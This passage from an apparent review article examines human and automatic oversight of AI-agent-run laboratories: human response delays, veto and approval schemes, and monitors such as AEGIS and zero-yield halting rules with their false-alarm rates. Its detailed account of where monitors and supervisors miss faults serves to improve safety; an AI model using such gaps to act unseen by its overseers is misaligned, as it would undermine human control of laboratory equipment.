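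Each row is a single campaign, and the model's answers vary between runs, so the bottom row doesn't show that monitoring makes things worse. The 15 repeats measure how reliably a mixture performs, not how reliably a way of working finds it. The order could change if each campaign ran another ten batches.

The chemists' lead took 34.65 person-hours of reading, discussion and planning, according to their log, or 13 minutes per vial. *La Agente Óptima* reports about one hour of reasoning by the agent for the same number of experiments, with twice the throughput. The gap may be larger, because the log's total is the sum of its entries, and many of those are meetings of three or four people. If the entries record how long each meeting lasted, rather than the combined time of everyone present, the team spent about 87 person-hours.

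More than half of the recorded time, 18 hours, came before the chemists' first batch. They planned six batches at once, 96 vials in all, and tested most mixtures three times. This gave them much less chance to react to results than the model had, but anybody on the team could look over the plan before the robot began. People could also review an agent's plan early if the agent proposed several batches ahead.

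The study deliberately limited how far the team could step in without taking over. The team could see physical changes in some mixtures that the model couldn't detect, and the software would have let them pass this on, but they withheld it to keep the comparison fair. The experiment therefore compares chemists with a model that lacked some of their information. It doesn't show how well the model would have done if the chemists had occasionally shared what they saw.

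Separate experiments hint that such a tip could have been valuable. The visible changes and higher yields prompted the team to look more closely at the detergent in the best mixtures. They took an early winner and replaced its detergent with each of two similar ones. One raised hydrogen production from 93 to 108 micromoles per hour, or 16%, averaged over five vials of each mixture. Neither alternative was on the model's list of ingredients, so the model could not have found this improvement unless a person had expanded the list.

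The RoboChem-Flex campaign has a human comparison as well. People had previously directed an optimisation of the same reaction on the same robot.

| | Agent and operator | Human-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 23 | 50 |
| Best yield | 58.8% | 70.9% |
| Best yield for the same spending on consumables | 58.8% | 63.9% |
| Runs with no product | 2 | 27 |

The agent's campaign used 39% as much starting material and cost 13% less in total, even with language model fees included. People reached a better yield with either budget. The two campaigns had almost the same number of productive runs, 21 against 23. Some of the 27 runs that produced nothing were probably useful to the optimiser, so it isn't clear that somebody should have vetoed them.

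This comparison provides very little evidence about the effect of intervening. The human-directed campaign also used Bayesian optimisation, so people were not picking each run by hand. In the agent's campaign, an operator changed the goal. That campaign also spent 14 of its 23 runs pursuing two goals, which puts it at a disadvantage when the two are compared on yield, and it stopped sooner. Any of these differences could account for the gap of 12 percentage points.

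### The comparison nobody has made

Finding out whether an intervention helped requires running the campaign both with and without it, which is almost never possible for long campaigns. Snapp and Brown's experience with their two-year campaign at Boston University is a good reason to take human steering seriously, but a laboratory will not spend another two years repeating the work without human intervention.

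Other recent studies look at how people and models can share the job of proposing experiments, which is different from watching a campaign and stepping in occasionally. In *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, Bassen, Stiles and colleagues (2026) tested recipes from both people and models in the laboratory and gave the results back to both. In *Closed-Loop Molecular Design with Calibrated Deference* (Cheng, Kwabi and colleagues, 2026), an agent led the design of a battery molecule in close partnership with chemists, and part of its job was to recognise when its own tools or assumptions were failing.

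The Liverpool team ran one properly repeated test of human input, but it covered only the start of a campaign and involved no lab work. They asked the model for its first batch 20 times with ten background files from the chemists and 20 times without. The detergent that later proved important appeared in 14 of the 20 batches with the files and in four of the 20 without. The model found the key earlier paper every time it had the files, and in a quarter of the attempts when it had to search for itself.

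In 20 further restarts from batch 24, the proposed batches differed from each other only about a quarter as much as the first batches proposed without files. This suggests that advice has more influence early on, before results accumulate around one recipe, but nobody tested this by giving the model new background files at batch 24.

A physical experiment with the same design would take a lot of robot time. Suppose the best yield has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across repeated campaigns, and an intervention raises it by 5 points on average. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the effect would require about 16 campaigns with the intervention and 16 without it. If each campaign took 34 hours of robot time, as on RoboChem-Flex, all 32 would take 45 days of continuous running.

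With branching, this takes far fewer runs. On RoboChem-Flex, the goal changed after run 20, and the campaign ended three runs later. A laboratory could save the state at run 20 and repeat only the last three runs, 16 times with the new goal and 16 times with the old one. At an hour and a half per run, this would take 144 hours, or six days. The comparison would show whether changing the goal helped, but only for that campaign at that point. Where a laboratory has already measured everything, as in Toronto, it could replay the interventions on stored data without using any chemicals.

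Vetoes are even simpler to test. When a chemist vetoes a harmless, cheap run, the software could choose at random, with even odds, whether to carry it out anyway. Suppose a chemist vetoes 20 such runs in a month and ten go ahead. If nine of those fail, the chemist's judgement is saving the laboratory a good deal of work, but if six are among the best of the campaign, the chemist should probably veto less. The ten runs would take a few hours of instrument time, and the laboratory would learn whether its vetoes help, which it can't learn from any of these campaigns. The test should never include runs that a chemist considers dangerous.

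## How quickly do people notice a problem and respond?

No study appears to have measured how long people take to notice faults in an autonomous laboratory, so the evidence comes from a few incidents and from experiments with pilots, drone operators and air traffic controllers. Nobody has published how many hours passed before the Liverpool team noticed that its detector was saturated.

A person's share of the intervention delay has four parts: seeing a sign, recognising it as a problem, deciding what to do, and acting from wherever they are. Suppose a tube starts to leak at 02:00 during an overnight campaign. At 06:00 a chemist opens the camera page and sees a dark patch under the pump, but mistakes it for a shadow for ten minutes. They then spend 15 minutes working out which tube is leaking and whether the run is worth saving, and 40 minutes travelling to the laboratory. The response takes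 five hours and five minutes, and four of those hours pass before the chemist sees anything. Looking at 03:00 instead of 06:00 would save three hours, while deciding twice as fast would save less than eight minutes.

### Incidents with published times

Sadler, Graham and Worley (2026), in *Big Brains, Tiny Board*, describe a camera that photographs vials of fruit flies every ten minutes so that biologists can record when the larvae form pupae. During development, work on an unrelated dashboard stopped the video service that supplied the pictures. Nothing restarted it, and nobody was checking whether new files were arriving, so the series lost 51 hours, or about 306 pictures, before anyone noticed. Sadler and colleagues later added a separate service that messages the researcher's phone when the camera's computer stops checking in.

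A delay of similar length occurred in a computer search for materials that store methane. Kim (2026), in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, first tested the set-up for 65.5 hours with two AI agents. One agent lost 39.2 hours because a message about an account limit went unanswered. The test also showed that files meant to prove a session was alive could look active when the session was blocked or dead.

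In the main study, the 16 agents that could ask for help sent 58 requests, nearly all about infrastructure. Of these, 42 received an answer before the agent's campaign ended, seven received one after it ended, and nine received none. The rules had promised only that each request would be logged and read. People can also respond to a problem that doesn't exist. A false notice about the infrastructure went out to all the agents, and four of them abandoned calculations that were working. The retraction came a day later.

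The A-Lab is closer to the campaigns in question than these cases, which involved a camera and a computer cluster. A jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty precursor container halts its work. According to Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, a sleeping graduate student then gets an alert and can log in from bed, check the cameras and try to fix the fault. It would be useful to know how long this usually takes. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) notes that the lab's 353 experiments over 17 days still needed people for cleaning, restocking and hardware faults. That is about one experiment every 70 minutes, so if a student slept through an alert for seven hours, the lab could lose about six experiments.

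Published benchmarks measure how long a laboratory can run without people. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues, 2023) proposes a standard test in which robots mix dyes to match a target colour. In the longest run, robots at Argonne National Laboratory completed 387 commands and mixed 128 colours in 8 hours and 12 minutes without human help, about as long as the Toronto agent's longest stretch without a message. This result is very informative about reliability but does not measure supervision. The benchmark also counts a command as complete when the instrument reports success, so a pipette that draws up air without detecting it would still add to the score.

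The time between human interventions is also a poor measure of how quickly people notice and respond to problems. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) describes software that ran machine-learning experiments for more than 30 days, while people gave it instructions about once every three to five days, mostly to change direction. Between instructions, they may have checked the results every hour or not at all.

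People standing next to the equipment can be much faster. *Roboclock* (2026), a benchmark for robots' handling of time, cites records from four intensive care units in which alarms for a disconnected ventilator lasted 23.3 seconds on average and 55 at most. But dealing with the problem can take much longer than spotting it. *Roboclock* also cites a surprise drill in which 12 operators faced a broken vial that supposedly held a toxic drug. They took 17.3 minutes on average to handle the spill before training and 11.9 minutes afterwards.

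### What a remote scientist can't see

The alerts at the A-Lab work for faults that stop the equipment. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* calls these explicit failures, in which a device reports an error or becomes unavailable. For example, a liquid handler may report "no liquid detected" when it reaches an empty well. Some explicit failures are hard to interpret. If a command times out, the instrument may have carried out all, part or none of it.

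An implicit failure raises no error. If an incubator's temperature sensor has drifted, the display can show the requested temperature while the chamber is too warm. The detector in Liverpool also failed without raising an error.

Someone in the room might catch such a fault by accident, by hearing a pump straining, smelling solvent or seeing a droplet on the bench. Remote scientists have only logs, dashboards and a limited set of sensor readings. Some incubators send little more than an alarm when conditions leave the permitted range, so a remote scientist can't watch the temperature approach the limit. The paper's main concern is that drift and contamination can build up over many runs, whereas explicit failures soon block the runs behind them.

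Suppose a pump delivers 1% less catalyst with each run, and yields normally vary by three percentage points. After 20 runs the pump delivers about 18% less than it should, but no single change stands out from the normal variation. A chemist could compare the latest yield with the first if every run used the same settings, but an optimiser changes them each time, so the chemist doesn't know what yield to expect.

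*AEGIS* (2026), which proposes software to check liquid-handling robots, points out that nobody can inspect every well once a laboratory works at scale. At ten seconds per well, a 96-well plate takes 16 minutes to inspect, and 20 plates a day would take more than five hours.

Even when people see an odd result, they may not recognise it as a fault. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists three explanations for a low or missing signal: the equipment failed, the experiment worked and gave a negative result, or the measurement was ambiguous. People can't tell which applies just from seeing that the signal is low or missing. On RoboChem-Flex and in Liverpool, they needed the raw signal to tell, and a dashboard of final results would have left it out.

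### Watching for rare faults

People are also poor at watching for things that rarely happen. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour.

Automation that usually works makes this worse, at least for people who have something else to do. Parasuraman and two colleagues tested this in a flight simulation in 1993. Participants steered and managed fuel while an automated system watched the engines and sometimes missed a fault. Within about 20 minutes, they were much worse at catching the system's misses if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. When watching the engines was their only task, they caught the misses well under both conditions. A scientist who supervises a campaign while writing a paper is more like the participants who had several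 tasks.

Better displays can help people notice faults much faster. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) asked five experienced drone operators to monitor the health of several simulated aircraft, and improved the display in stages. At first the operators checked each aircraft's readings against a paper checklist, one aircraft at a time. A round of five aircraft took 25 minutes, and the operators found most faults late. When one screen showed all the aircraft, with warnings next to abnormal readings, they detected a fault in five seconds on average.

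The warnings didn't help the operators find the cause, which still took 13 minutes on average. That time fell only when they could open a graph of how a reading had changed. They then found the cause in less than five minutes in 95% of cases. Similarly, an alert for aircraft that left their planned route cut the time to notice a deviation from three minutes to five seconds but changed little else.

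The same five people tried each display in turn, at least a month apart, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Porat and colleagues also warn that the graphs suit mature systems, in which faults are few and people know what each reading implies. Diagnosing faults also took attention away from monitoring. Operators could supervise 15 to 17 aircraft with simple warnings, but only about ten when they also used the graphs.

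In a laboratory, a red light next to "pump 2" would help people notice a fault sooner. A graph of the pump's pressure over the past three hours would be more useful for deciding what to do, because a slow rise suggests a clog and a sudden drop suggests a leak.

### Approving an action or vetoing it in time

At level 5 of the ten-level scale, a person must approve each action, which researchers call management by consent. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto an action, which they call management by exception.

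Experiments have not settled whether management by consent or management by exception works better. Ruff and colleagues compared them in 2002 with people supervising simulated aircraft. According to Porat and colleagues, consent clearly beat both exception and manual control. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a later study by Ruff's group found no difference.

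Cummings and Mitchell tested a veto with a time limit. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones that attacked targets on a schedule, in two 30-minute sessions. Three people worked at each of four levels of computer support. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, and a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each action so that the person could veto it. Occasionally, a message in a chat window cancelled a target. The person had to connect that message with a box elsewhere on the display to prevent a wrong strike.

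Across all four groups, the drones destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busier session. The group with the veto made more of these errors than the two groups with intermediate support, although it did slightly better on questions about what was currently happening. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, a tendency to accept what a computer does without looking for evidence against it. Their suspicion is reasonable but weakly supported, because each group had only three people and the difference was not statistically significant.

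Having to combine information from two places seems to matter at least as much, and laboratories have the same problem. The queue may show that Run 3 is set to 80 °C, while the reason to veto it is in a colleague's email about the new solvent.

The experiment also doesn't show that asking first is better. In the busier session, the group whose computer suggested changes to the schedule scored worst, mainly because its members kept asking to postpone deadlines. One overloaded operator tried to supervise all four drones and left one circling for nearly five minutes before noticing that it had stopped following its plan. Another concentrated on two drones at a time and did better, despite missing three targets. Somebody in charge of four campaigns might also do better by pausing two than by trying to watch all four.

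People can approve actions they should refuse even when they are paying attention. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that pilots often failed to detect conflicts in actions that the automation proposed, and so approved them. They did worse under time pressure and when they trusted air traffic control highly. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Olson attributes this partly to poor feedback and partly to the pilots' inability to predict what the system would do, so they had no expectation to check its actions against. The chemist with the failing pump is in much the same position.

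Suppose a chemist looks at 70% of the queued runs before they start and recognises 60% of the bad ones among those. If runs start unless the chemist vetoes them, the chemist will stop 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the bad runs. If every run has to wait for approval, the chemist looks at all of them, stops 60% of the bad ones and approves the other 40%. Requiring approval ensures that no run starts unseen, but it doesn't help the chemist recognise a bad one. The 60% may also fall if the chemist has to approve hundreds of harmless runs.

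### Deciding whether to step in

A person who has recognised a problem may still hesitate to act, often for good reasons. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, asked four experienced air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to solve an emergency together. The emergency was set in a future system where aircraft choose their own routes and controllers step in only when necessary. One aircraft had lost its radio just after reporting a climb, so nobody knew its altitude or what its crew intended, and other traffic was approaching.

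One controller proposed taking charge of every approaching aircraft, but the others objected that this would overload them. They then considered controlling only the nearest few, then just warning the pilots. Eventually one asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" The group never agreed on an answer. The discussion had no time limit, so the study shows how people reason about stepping in but not how long they take to do it.

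Dekker and Woods conclude that intervening early is hard to justify, but that waiting makes the intervention hard to carry out. Suppose an optimiser repeats a run and the yield drops from 62% to 50%. A chemist who pauses the campaign at once may lose a night's work over a drop that was only ordinary noise. Waiting for two more 30-minute runs would give the chemist better evidence, but it would take an hour and leave less reagent.

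Deciding whether to step in is harder when software is already dealing with the problem. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, which is a disturbance in the process, from an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is handling the disturbance won't manage. A failed droplet measurement at RAISE is an anomaly, and since the program retries it, a person who steps in after the first failure may only get in the way. In steelworks in the 1970s, supervisors had this difficulty because they didn't know how their actions would interact with the automatic corrections, and they frequently let problems grow.

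Experience may help less than one would hope, because somebody who pauses early never finds out whether the problem would have gone away by itself. After a few pauses that seem needless, they may start to wait longer, until a near miss makes them cautious again.

### From 30-second vetoes to week-long campaigns

The times from aviation and drone studies don't carry over directly to laboratories. Participants were awake, sat in front of the right screen and knew that something would soon go wrong. A scientist in charge of a five-day campaign looks at it now and then. Suppose the scientist looks every T hours and has a probability p of recognising the fault at each look. A fault that starts at a random moment waits T/2 on average for the next look, and every miss adds another T. The average number of misses is 1/p − 1, so:

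average time to notice = T × (1/p − 1/2)

| Time between looks | Recognises it every time | Recognises it half the time | Recognises it a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 45 seconds | 1 minute 45 seconds |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours | 28 hours |

The controlled studies mostly help estimate p. Scattered information, misplaced trust and a lack of expectations probably make faults hard to recognise in a laboratory too. T depends on working hours, sleep and weekends, which a 30-minute simulation can't capture. Because p and T multiply, a display that is merely confusing in a cockpit could delay a laboratory by a day.

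The formula is too simple because it treats each look as an independent chance to notice the problem. A chemist who doesn't know that a detector can saturate will miss the problem every time, while drift becomes easier to see as it grows. The effects of time pressure that Olson found may also be weaker in laboratories, where, unlike in cockpits, many faults leave time to ask a colleague or inspect the raw data.

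An alert removes most of the wait before someone next checks the campaign, provided somebody is awake to read it. Most of the remaining delay is the time people take to diagnose the fault and act on it.

### Repairing a robot from a distance

The best timings for acting on a laboratory fault come from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where Wu and colleagues staged three faults and had people clear them with a remotely controlled robot arm. Six men with little experience of remote control made 86 attempts in total, using a 3D mouse and watching through a camera on the arm's wrist. Of the three faults, the dropped vial required the most complex movements.

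The participants succeeded in 70.5% of attempts when one central knob controlled every movement, and in 80.4% when two of the three rotations had separate keys. Successful attempts were also 25.6 seconds faster on average with the separate keys. An attempt failed if, for example, the arm hit something, overreached or pushed hard enough to trigger its force protection. In a working laboratory, a failed rescue could break a second vial.

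In another experiment, eight people steered the arm around obstacles until its camera lined up with a marker. Each made 12 attempts, the first six without guidance. Successful unguided attempts took 77 seconds on average. After watching demonstrations of two possible paths, the participants needed 39 to 43 seconds. Practice probably explains part of the improvement, because the guided attempts always came second.

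The success rate matters more than the time taken. Fewer than half of the eight people's first and second attempts succeeded, but all eight succeeded on their sixth. If a laboratory needs such a rescue once every few months, whoever is on call may always be nearly as unpractised as someone on a first attempt. Regular practice on an empty vial would be a simple remedy.

The participants also knew what had gone wrong and had the controls in front of them. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) is a little closer to a real night shift because remote and on-site operators had to leave another task when a nursing robot failed. It measured the time from the notification to the repair. Like the Livermore trials, it did not measure how long people take to notice a fault that nobody has reported.

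Connection delay also slows people down. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people drove a mobile robot more slowly as the delay grew, with the first clear drop in speed between delays of 200 and 300 milliseconds. Slowing down is sensible because the picture shows where the robot was a moment ago, but it makes repairs from home take longer.

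Some repairs need a person on site. *Autonomous Quantum Measurement with Agentic AI* (2026) describes software that measures the electrical properties of materials at low temperatures. The software can hold back new runs and try to switch off the current source, but it cannot rewire a sample, repair a contact or confirm that someone else has.

Other laboratories require a person on site as a precaution. In the flow-chemistry set-up in *La Agente Óptima*, the software restarts a campaign by itself after most unexpected faults. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, it stops and waits for a person to take responsibility for the state of the robot's deck. The confirmation window opens on the robot's computer because the designers wanted somebody to look at the deck before the robot moved again. If the chemist is away when the alert arrives, the response time therefore includes the journey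 to the laboratory.

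## Can automatic monitors catch problems sooner?

Noticing the problem is often the slowest part of the response, and software could shorten it by checking a sensor every second all night. The published tests and campaign logs suggest that monitors are good at catching faults that somebody anticipated. They are much weaker on faults that nobody described, and some raise so many false alarms that they shouldn't stop the equipment by themselves.

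### Pausing when a signal leaves its range

Bluesky's automatic monitors, called suspenders, each watch one signal, such as the beam current at a synchrotron. In an example from NSLS-II, the monitor suspends the plan when the current falls below 2 and lets it continue once the current rises above 3. Bluesky's engine then returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the interrupted measurement.

If the current wavered between 1.9 and 2.1, a single threshold of 2 would stop and restart the scan every few seconds, and a long reading might never finish. With separate thresholds of 2 and 3, the scan stops once and waits for the current to recover clearly.

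Other ready-made suspenders respond to an on/off signal, a value outside a band or a departure from an expected value. A laboratory can add a waiting period before the plan resumes and extra steps during the suspension, such as closing a shutter. A person can take over by pressing Ctrl+C twice.

Suspenders suit problems that go away by themselves. They are less suitable when the sample changes during the wait. A plan without checkpoints aborts instead of suspending. Suspenders also depend on accurate sensor readings. If a thermometer sticks at 60 °C, its reading stays within the permitted band while the vessel overheats.

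*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter monitor that would label old or missing measurements and block actions when the data are too poor. It would also check timed rules during long waits, such as a requirement that a vessel cool below 40 °C within 20 minutes. Zhang and colleagues have not yet completed the monitor's hardware and safety tests.

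### Halting after five zeros

In the RoboChem-Flex campaign, the monitor checked for consecutive zero yields. The robot measured yield by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), where the product appears as a peak in a spectrum. According to *La Agente Óptima*, the operator suggested stopping if the instrument found no peak, or the yield was zero, five or six times in a row. The agent's program flagged each zero and would have halted the campaign at the fifth in a row.

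A single zero can be a real result, as the first run showed, but five in a row more strongly suggest a broken instrument. Runs lasted about 40 to 60 minutes, so waiting for five zeros would have wasted between three and five hours if the instrument was broken.

The rule is far slower if the fault comes and goes. If each result has the same independent probability p of being zero, the average number of runs before five zeros in a row is:

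(1 − p⁵) ÷ ((1 − p) × p⁵)

An instrument that loses 60% of its results would run for about 30 experiments before the halt, and one that loses half would run for 62.

After the campaign's best-yielding run, the next one crashed the analysis program. A repeat of the crashed run and the four runs that followed gave yields of 54.5, 0, 0, 45.8 and 0%. The longest streak of zeros was two, so the rule never applied. A technician later advised discarding every run from the crash onwards, and the campaign resumed with "refilled stocks", according to its file name. The published count of two zeros in 23 runs leaves out these three zeros.

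### How often would the rule stop a healthy campaign?

A streak of five zeros can start at the first run or after any non-zero result. In n runs, the expected number of streaks of five or more is therefore:

p⁵ × (1 + (n − 5) × (1 − p))

The human-directed campaign on the same robot had 27 zeros in 50 runs, so p is 0.54 and p⁵ is about 0.046. The part in brackets is 1 + 45 × 0.46 = 21.7, and multiplying it by p⁵ gives almost exactly one. The chance of at least one such streak is about 68%. For the agent's campaign, with two zeros in 23 runs, the same formula gives about 0.00009, or one chance in 11,500.

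| Zeros in a row before halting | Expected false halts at 27 zeros in 50 runs | Chance of a false halt at 2 zeros in 23 runs | Runs lost if the instrument dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 | 1 in 80 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1 in 11,500 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1 in 20 million | 8 |

The same rule could therefore cause almost no false alarms in one campaign and enough to be a nuisance in another, even with the same robot and reaction. A laboratory rarely knows its rate of zeros in advance. Even the agent's rate depends on which results are counted. Adding the five discarded results gives five zeros in 28 and raises the chance of a false halt to about one in 280.

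These figures assume that results are independent, which is rarely true when an optimiser chooses the runs. It often proposes several similar experiments, which tend to succeed or fail together. In the agent's campaign, experiments 7, 9, 10 and 11 all used the same catalyst, oxidant and two-minute reaction time, and yielded between 12 and 16%. If the reaction had needed three minutes to form any product, all four would have yielded 0% even with a working instrument.

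Clustered zeros can make false halts much more likely. If the overall share of zeros stays the same but a zero follows another zero 80% of the time, the expected number of false halts in the human-directed campaign rises from 1.0 to 2.2. In the agent's campaign, the chance of a false halt rises from one in 11,500 to roughly one in six.

An optimiser can also make long streaks rarer by moving away from settings that gave zero. Repeating one run that worked before is a better test than counting zeros. If conditions that gave 50% yesterday now give nothing, the reagents or the equipment are probably at fault, but if they give 50% again, the zeros are probably real.

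### Restarting after a fault, then calling a person

The control service on RoboChem-Flex counts equipment faults. It restarts after most of them but calls a person when the same fault occurs twice in a row. Restarting often fixes a lost connection or a slow sensor. The service does not restart after a configuration error or an impossible recipe, because the same failure would happen again.

The service treats two faults as the same if the type of error and the device match. It ignores the wording of the message because the times and volumes in it change with each fault. It also keeps its count when the server restarts, so a restart cannot accidentally clear the warning.

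A successful run clears the count, however, so a pump that fails on every other run would never trigger this rule, though a technician would surely want to know about it. The service is also slow to report delays. By default, it counts a run as late only after five times the usual duration. This avoids false alarms, but a run that usually takes 45 minutes, started at midnight and then stalled would not count as late until 03:45.

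### Checking the protocol and watching the pipette

*AEGIS*, published in July 2026, adds two monitors to the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost liquid handler that cannot sense whether liquid has entered or left its tip. One reads the robot's program before the run, and the other watches the pipette through a webcam.

The program check gives a language model 22 written rules, such as using a fresh tip between a DNA template and the control that should contain no template. The test used 24 programs, 13 of them with a planted error. All five language models found every planted error. They also found real errors in two official tutorials that the test had counted as correct. Each model wrongly flagged one to three of the remaining nine programs. A check took about 6 seconds with one of the faster models and 57 seconds with a free one, a negligible delay before a run of several hours.

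Those results are very good, but each planted error broke one of the written rules, so the test doesn't show how well the check would find errors the rules don't cover. Without the rules, the models still found every planted error but wrongly flagged between three and eight of the nine correct programs.

The webcam monitor takes four pictures of the tip for each well, and a simple statistical model scores how unusual they look. In a test on recorded images, the model caught 23 of 36 planted faults and raised false alarms on six of ten normal wells. It caught five of the six cases where nothing came out of the tip, but only one of the six air bubbles.

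When faults are rare, a false-alarm rate of 60% means that almost all alarms are false. If one well in 100 is faulty, 1,000 wells contain ten faulty wells and 990 good ones. At these rates the model would catch about six of the faults and raise 594 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. The 60% estimate is rough because it comes from ten normal wells, but even half that rate would make the alarms useless on their own.

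*AEGIS* therefore never lets the statistical model pause the robot. It sends suspicious wells to a language model that can interpret images, and only this second model can trigger a pause. People can also send every well to the second model, which raises the cost of checking a 96-well plate from an estimated $1.63 to $10.33. The live test repeated each condition five times.

| Planted fault | Liquid | Caught when only suspicious wells get a second check | Caught when every well does |
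|---|---|---|---|
| No tip | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested separately |
| Nothing drawn up | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Some liquid left in the tip | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Some liquid left in the tip | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Some liquid left in the tip | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The failure on water is serious because many laboratory liquids are colourless. The second model raised one false alarm in the live test, on a normal well of water. *AEGIS* gives no false-alarm rate for this stage, which had too few runs to estimate one reliably.

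The monitor took about 9.5 seconds to send a pause command after a failed dispense. The robot halted after 13.3 seconds on average, when it next dropped a tip. That is far faster than anyone checking from home, but it may still be too late for the next well, which the robot can start within five seconds if it uses one tip for several wells.

The webcam monitor also treats the first six wells of each run as normal and compares the later wells with them. One bad well among the six does little harm, but if the pipette delivers too little liquid from the start, the monitor may count the fault as normal.

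### Recognising robot failures in simulation

*LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that covers a wider range of accidents. It contains more than 20,000 simulated robot movements, some with planted failures such as a slipping beaker or a stirring rod that the robot never picked up. A model has to decide from a series of images whether something went wrong and, if so, in which frame.

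| Model and setting | Correctly judged whether there was a failure | Identified the right frame |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the benchmark, familiar scenes | 91% | 77% |
| Trained on the benchmark, new objects and scenes | 71% | 41% |
| General models, familiar scenes | 47–60% | 6–16% |

The general models, which included GPT-5.4 and older models, were little better than chance at detecting failures. Newer models may do better. The trained model's drop is more worrying, because research laboratories often have new objects on the bench.

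Wang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate or how long detection takes. Monitors with the same accuracy can make very different errors. If half the movements contain a failure, a model with 91% accuracy could miss 18% of failures and raise no false alarms, or it could catch every failure and flag 18% of normal movements. If a robot made 100 normal movements a day, the second model would stop it unnecessarily about 18 times a day.

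The trained model also suggested corrections to two robot-control programs. Their success rates rose by 4 to 16 percentage points in eight comparisons. Each comparison had only 25 attempts, so a gain of four points is one extra success.

### What monitors miss

A wrong reading can look plausible. The saturated detector in Liverpool reported hydrogen readings that were high but still below the true values, so neither a zero rule nor an equipment alarm would have been triggered.

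A monitor can catch such errors if it examines the raw signal. RoboChem-Flex rejected any measurement whose product peak was wider than 0.2 parts per million (ppm), the unit on the spectrum's horizontal axis. One run gave an ordinary-looking yield of 25%, but its peak was 0.33 ppm wide. The repeat gave 48.5% with a peak 0.11 ppm wide. For another set of conditions, the check rejected yields of 27% and 26% before a third attempt gave 45%. Without this check, the optimiser would have received about half the true yield in the best region it had found so far.

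Even this check may have missed a problem. A run between those two passed with a peak 0.17 ppm wide and a yield of only 20%. It used more oxidant than the neighbouring runs, which could explain the result, but nobody repeated the run.

Monitors don't help if the objective is wrong. RoboChem-Flex counted a peak within 3 ppm of −58 ppm as product. If a by-product had a sharp peak at −57 ppm, the campaign could have spent days maximising the by-product without triggering any monitor.

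The set-up can be wrong too. Before the first valid run, the instrument rejected a setting called the acquisition time, and the agent changed its value. The operator noticed that the failure was actually caused by the agent requesting a hydrogen measurement instead of a fluorine one.

Hazards that nobody wrote a rule for are the hardest to catch. A temperature limit won't reveal a leaking bottle, and a camera pointed at a pipette won't show a blocked vent. The program check in *AEGIS* suggests that language models can recognise some errors without a rule, though with many more false alarms.

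### Pausing automatically or alerting a person

Suppose an alarm sounds at midnight and nobody will respond until morning. Pausing loses the robot's time whether or not the alarm is real. Continuing loses nothing if the alarm is false, but wastes both robot time and materials if it is real. Pausing is therefore cheaper when:

chance that the alarm is real > T ÷ (T + M)

T is the value of the robot's time for one run, and M is the cost of the run's materials. Materials on RoboChem-Flex cost about €4 per run, so if the robot's time is worth €12, pausing is worthwhile only when the alarm is at least 75% likely to be real. If materials cost €36 per run instead, 25% is enough. The length of the night doesn't change these thresholds, because it multiplies the expected losses from pausing and from continuing equally.

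The formula leaves out injuries, damaged equipment and false results that mislead the optimiser, all of which are reasons to pause. A possible gas leak should stop the work even if most such alarms are false. The webcam's first-stage alarms would almost never justify a pause, because only one in 100 is a real fault.

An automatic pause still needs an alert, or the equipment may sit idle long after the problem has passed. After the second rejected NMR measurement of the same conditions, RoboChem-Flex waited about 21.5 hours, judging by the file timestamps, before the operator's third attempt, which succeeded.

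That evening, the operator asked for eight valid runs overnight. The first gave the campaign's best yield, and the second was the one that crashed the analysis program. The agent's program had no rule for repeating a run after that kind of failure, so it stopped, and the campaign didn't resume until the next morning.

The agent recommended inspecting the instrument's records first. The operator instead told it to treat the crash as another random NMR failure and try again. Earlier NMR failures had eventually passed on a repeat, which may be why this one looked harmless. The robot made six more runs, but the operator later discarded them and the crashed run because of the technician's advice. If the technician was right, the automatic stop had caught the problem at the first affected run.

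## What harm is done before a veto takes effect?

The laboratory keeps running experiments until a command takes effect. The harm done in that time depends on how many runs the problem affects and how much damage a single bad run can do.

### Counting the affected runs

If a problem affects every run from the moment it begins, the number of affected runs is roughly:

affected runs = run rate × intervention delay + runs already in flight

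The last term covers runs that started before the problem and hadn't finished. On a single instrument, there is at most one. In a laboratory that handles many samples at once, the number equals the run rate times the length of a run. The A-Lab's 353 experiments in 17 days come to about 21 a day, so if each sample spent two days in the laboratory, about 42 would be unfinished when something went wrong.

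The table shows how many runs three kinds of equipment would start in eight unattended hours at full rate. The pace for RAISE comes from *La Agente Óptima*.

| Equipment | Pace | Runs in eight hours | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE, contact angles | One a minute | 480 | Water, ethanol and detergent |
| LC-MS in Toronto | One every 15 minutes | 32 | 6.4 microlitres of sample |
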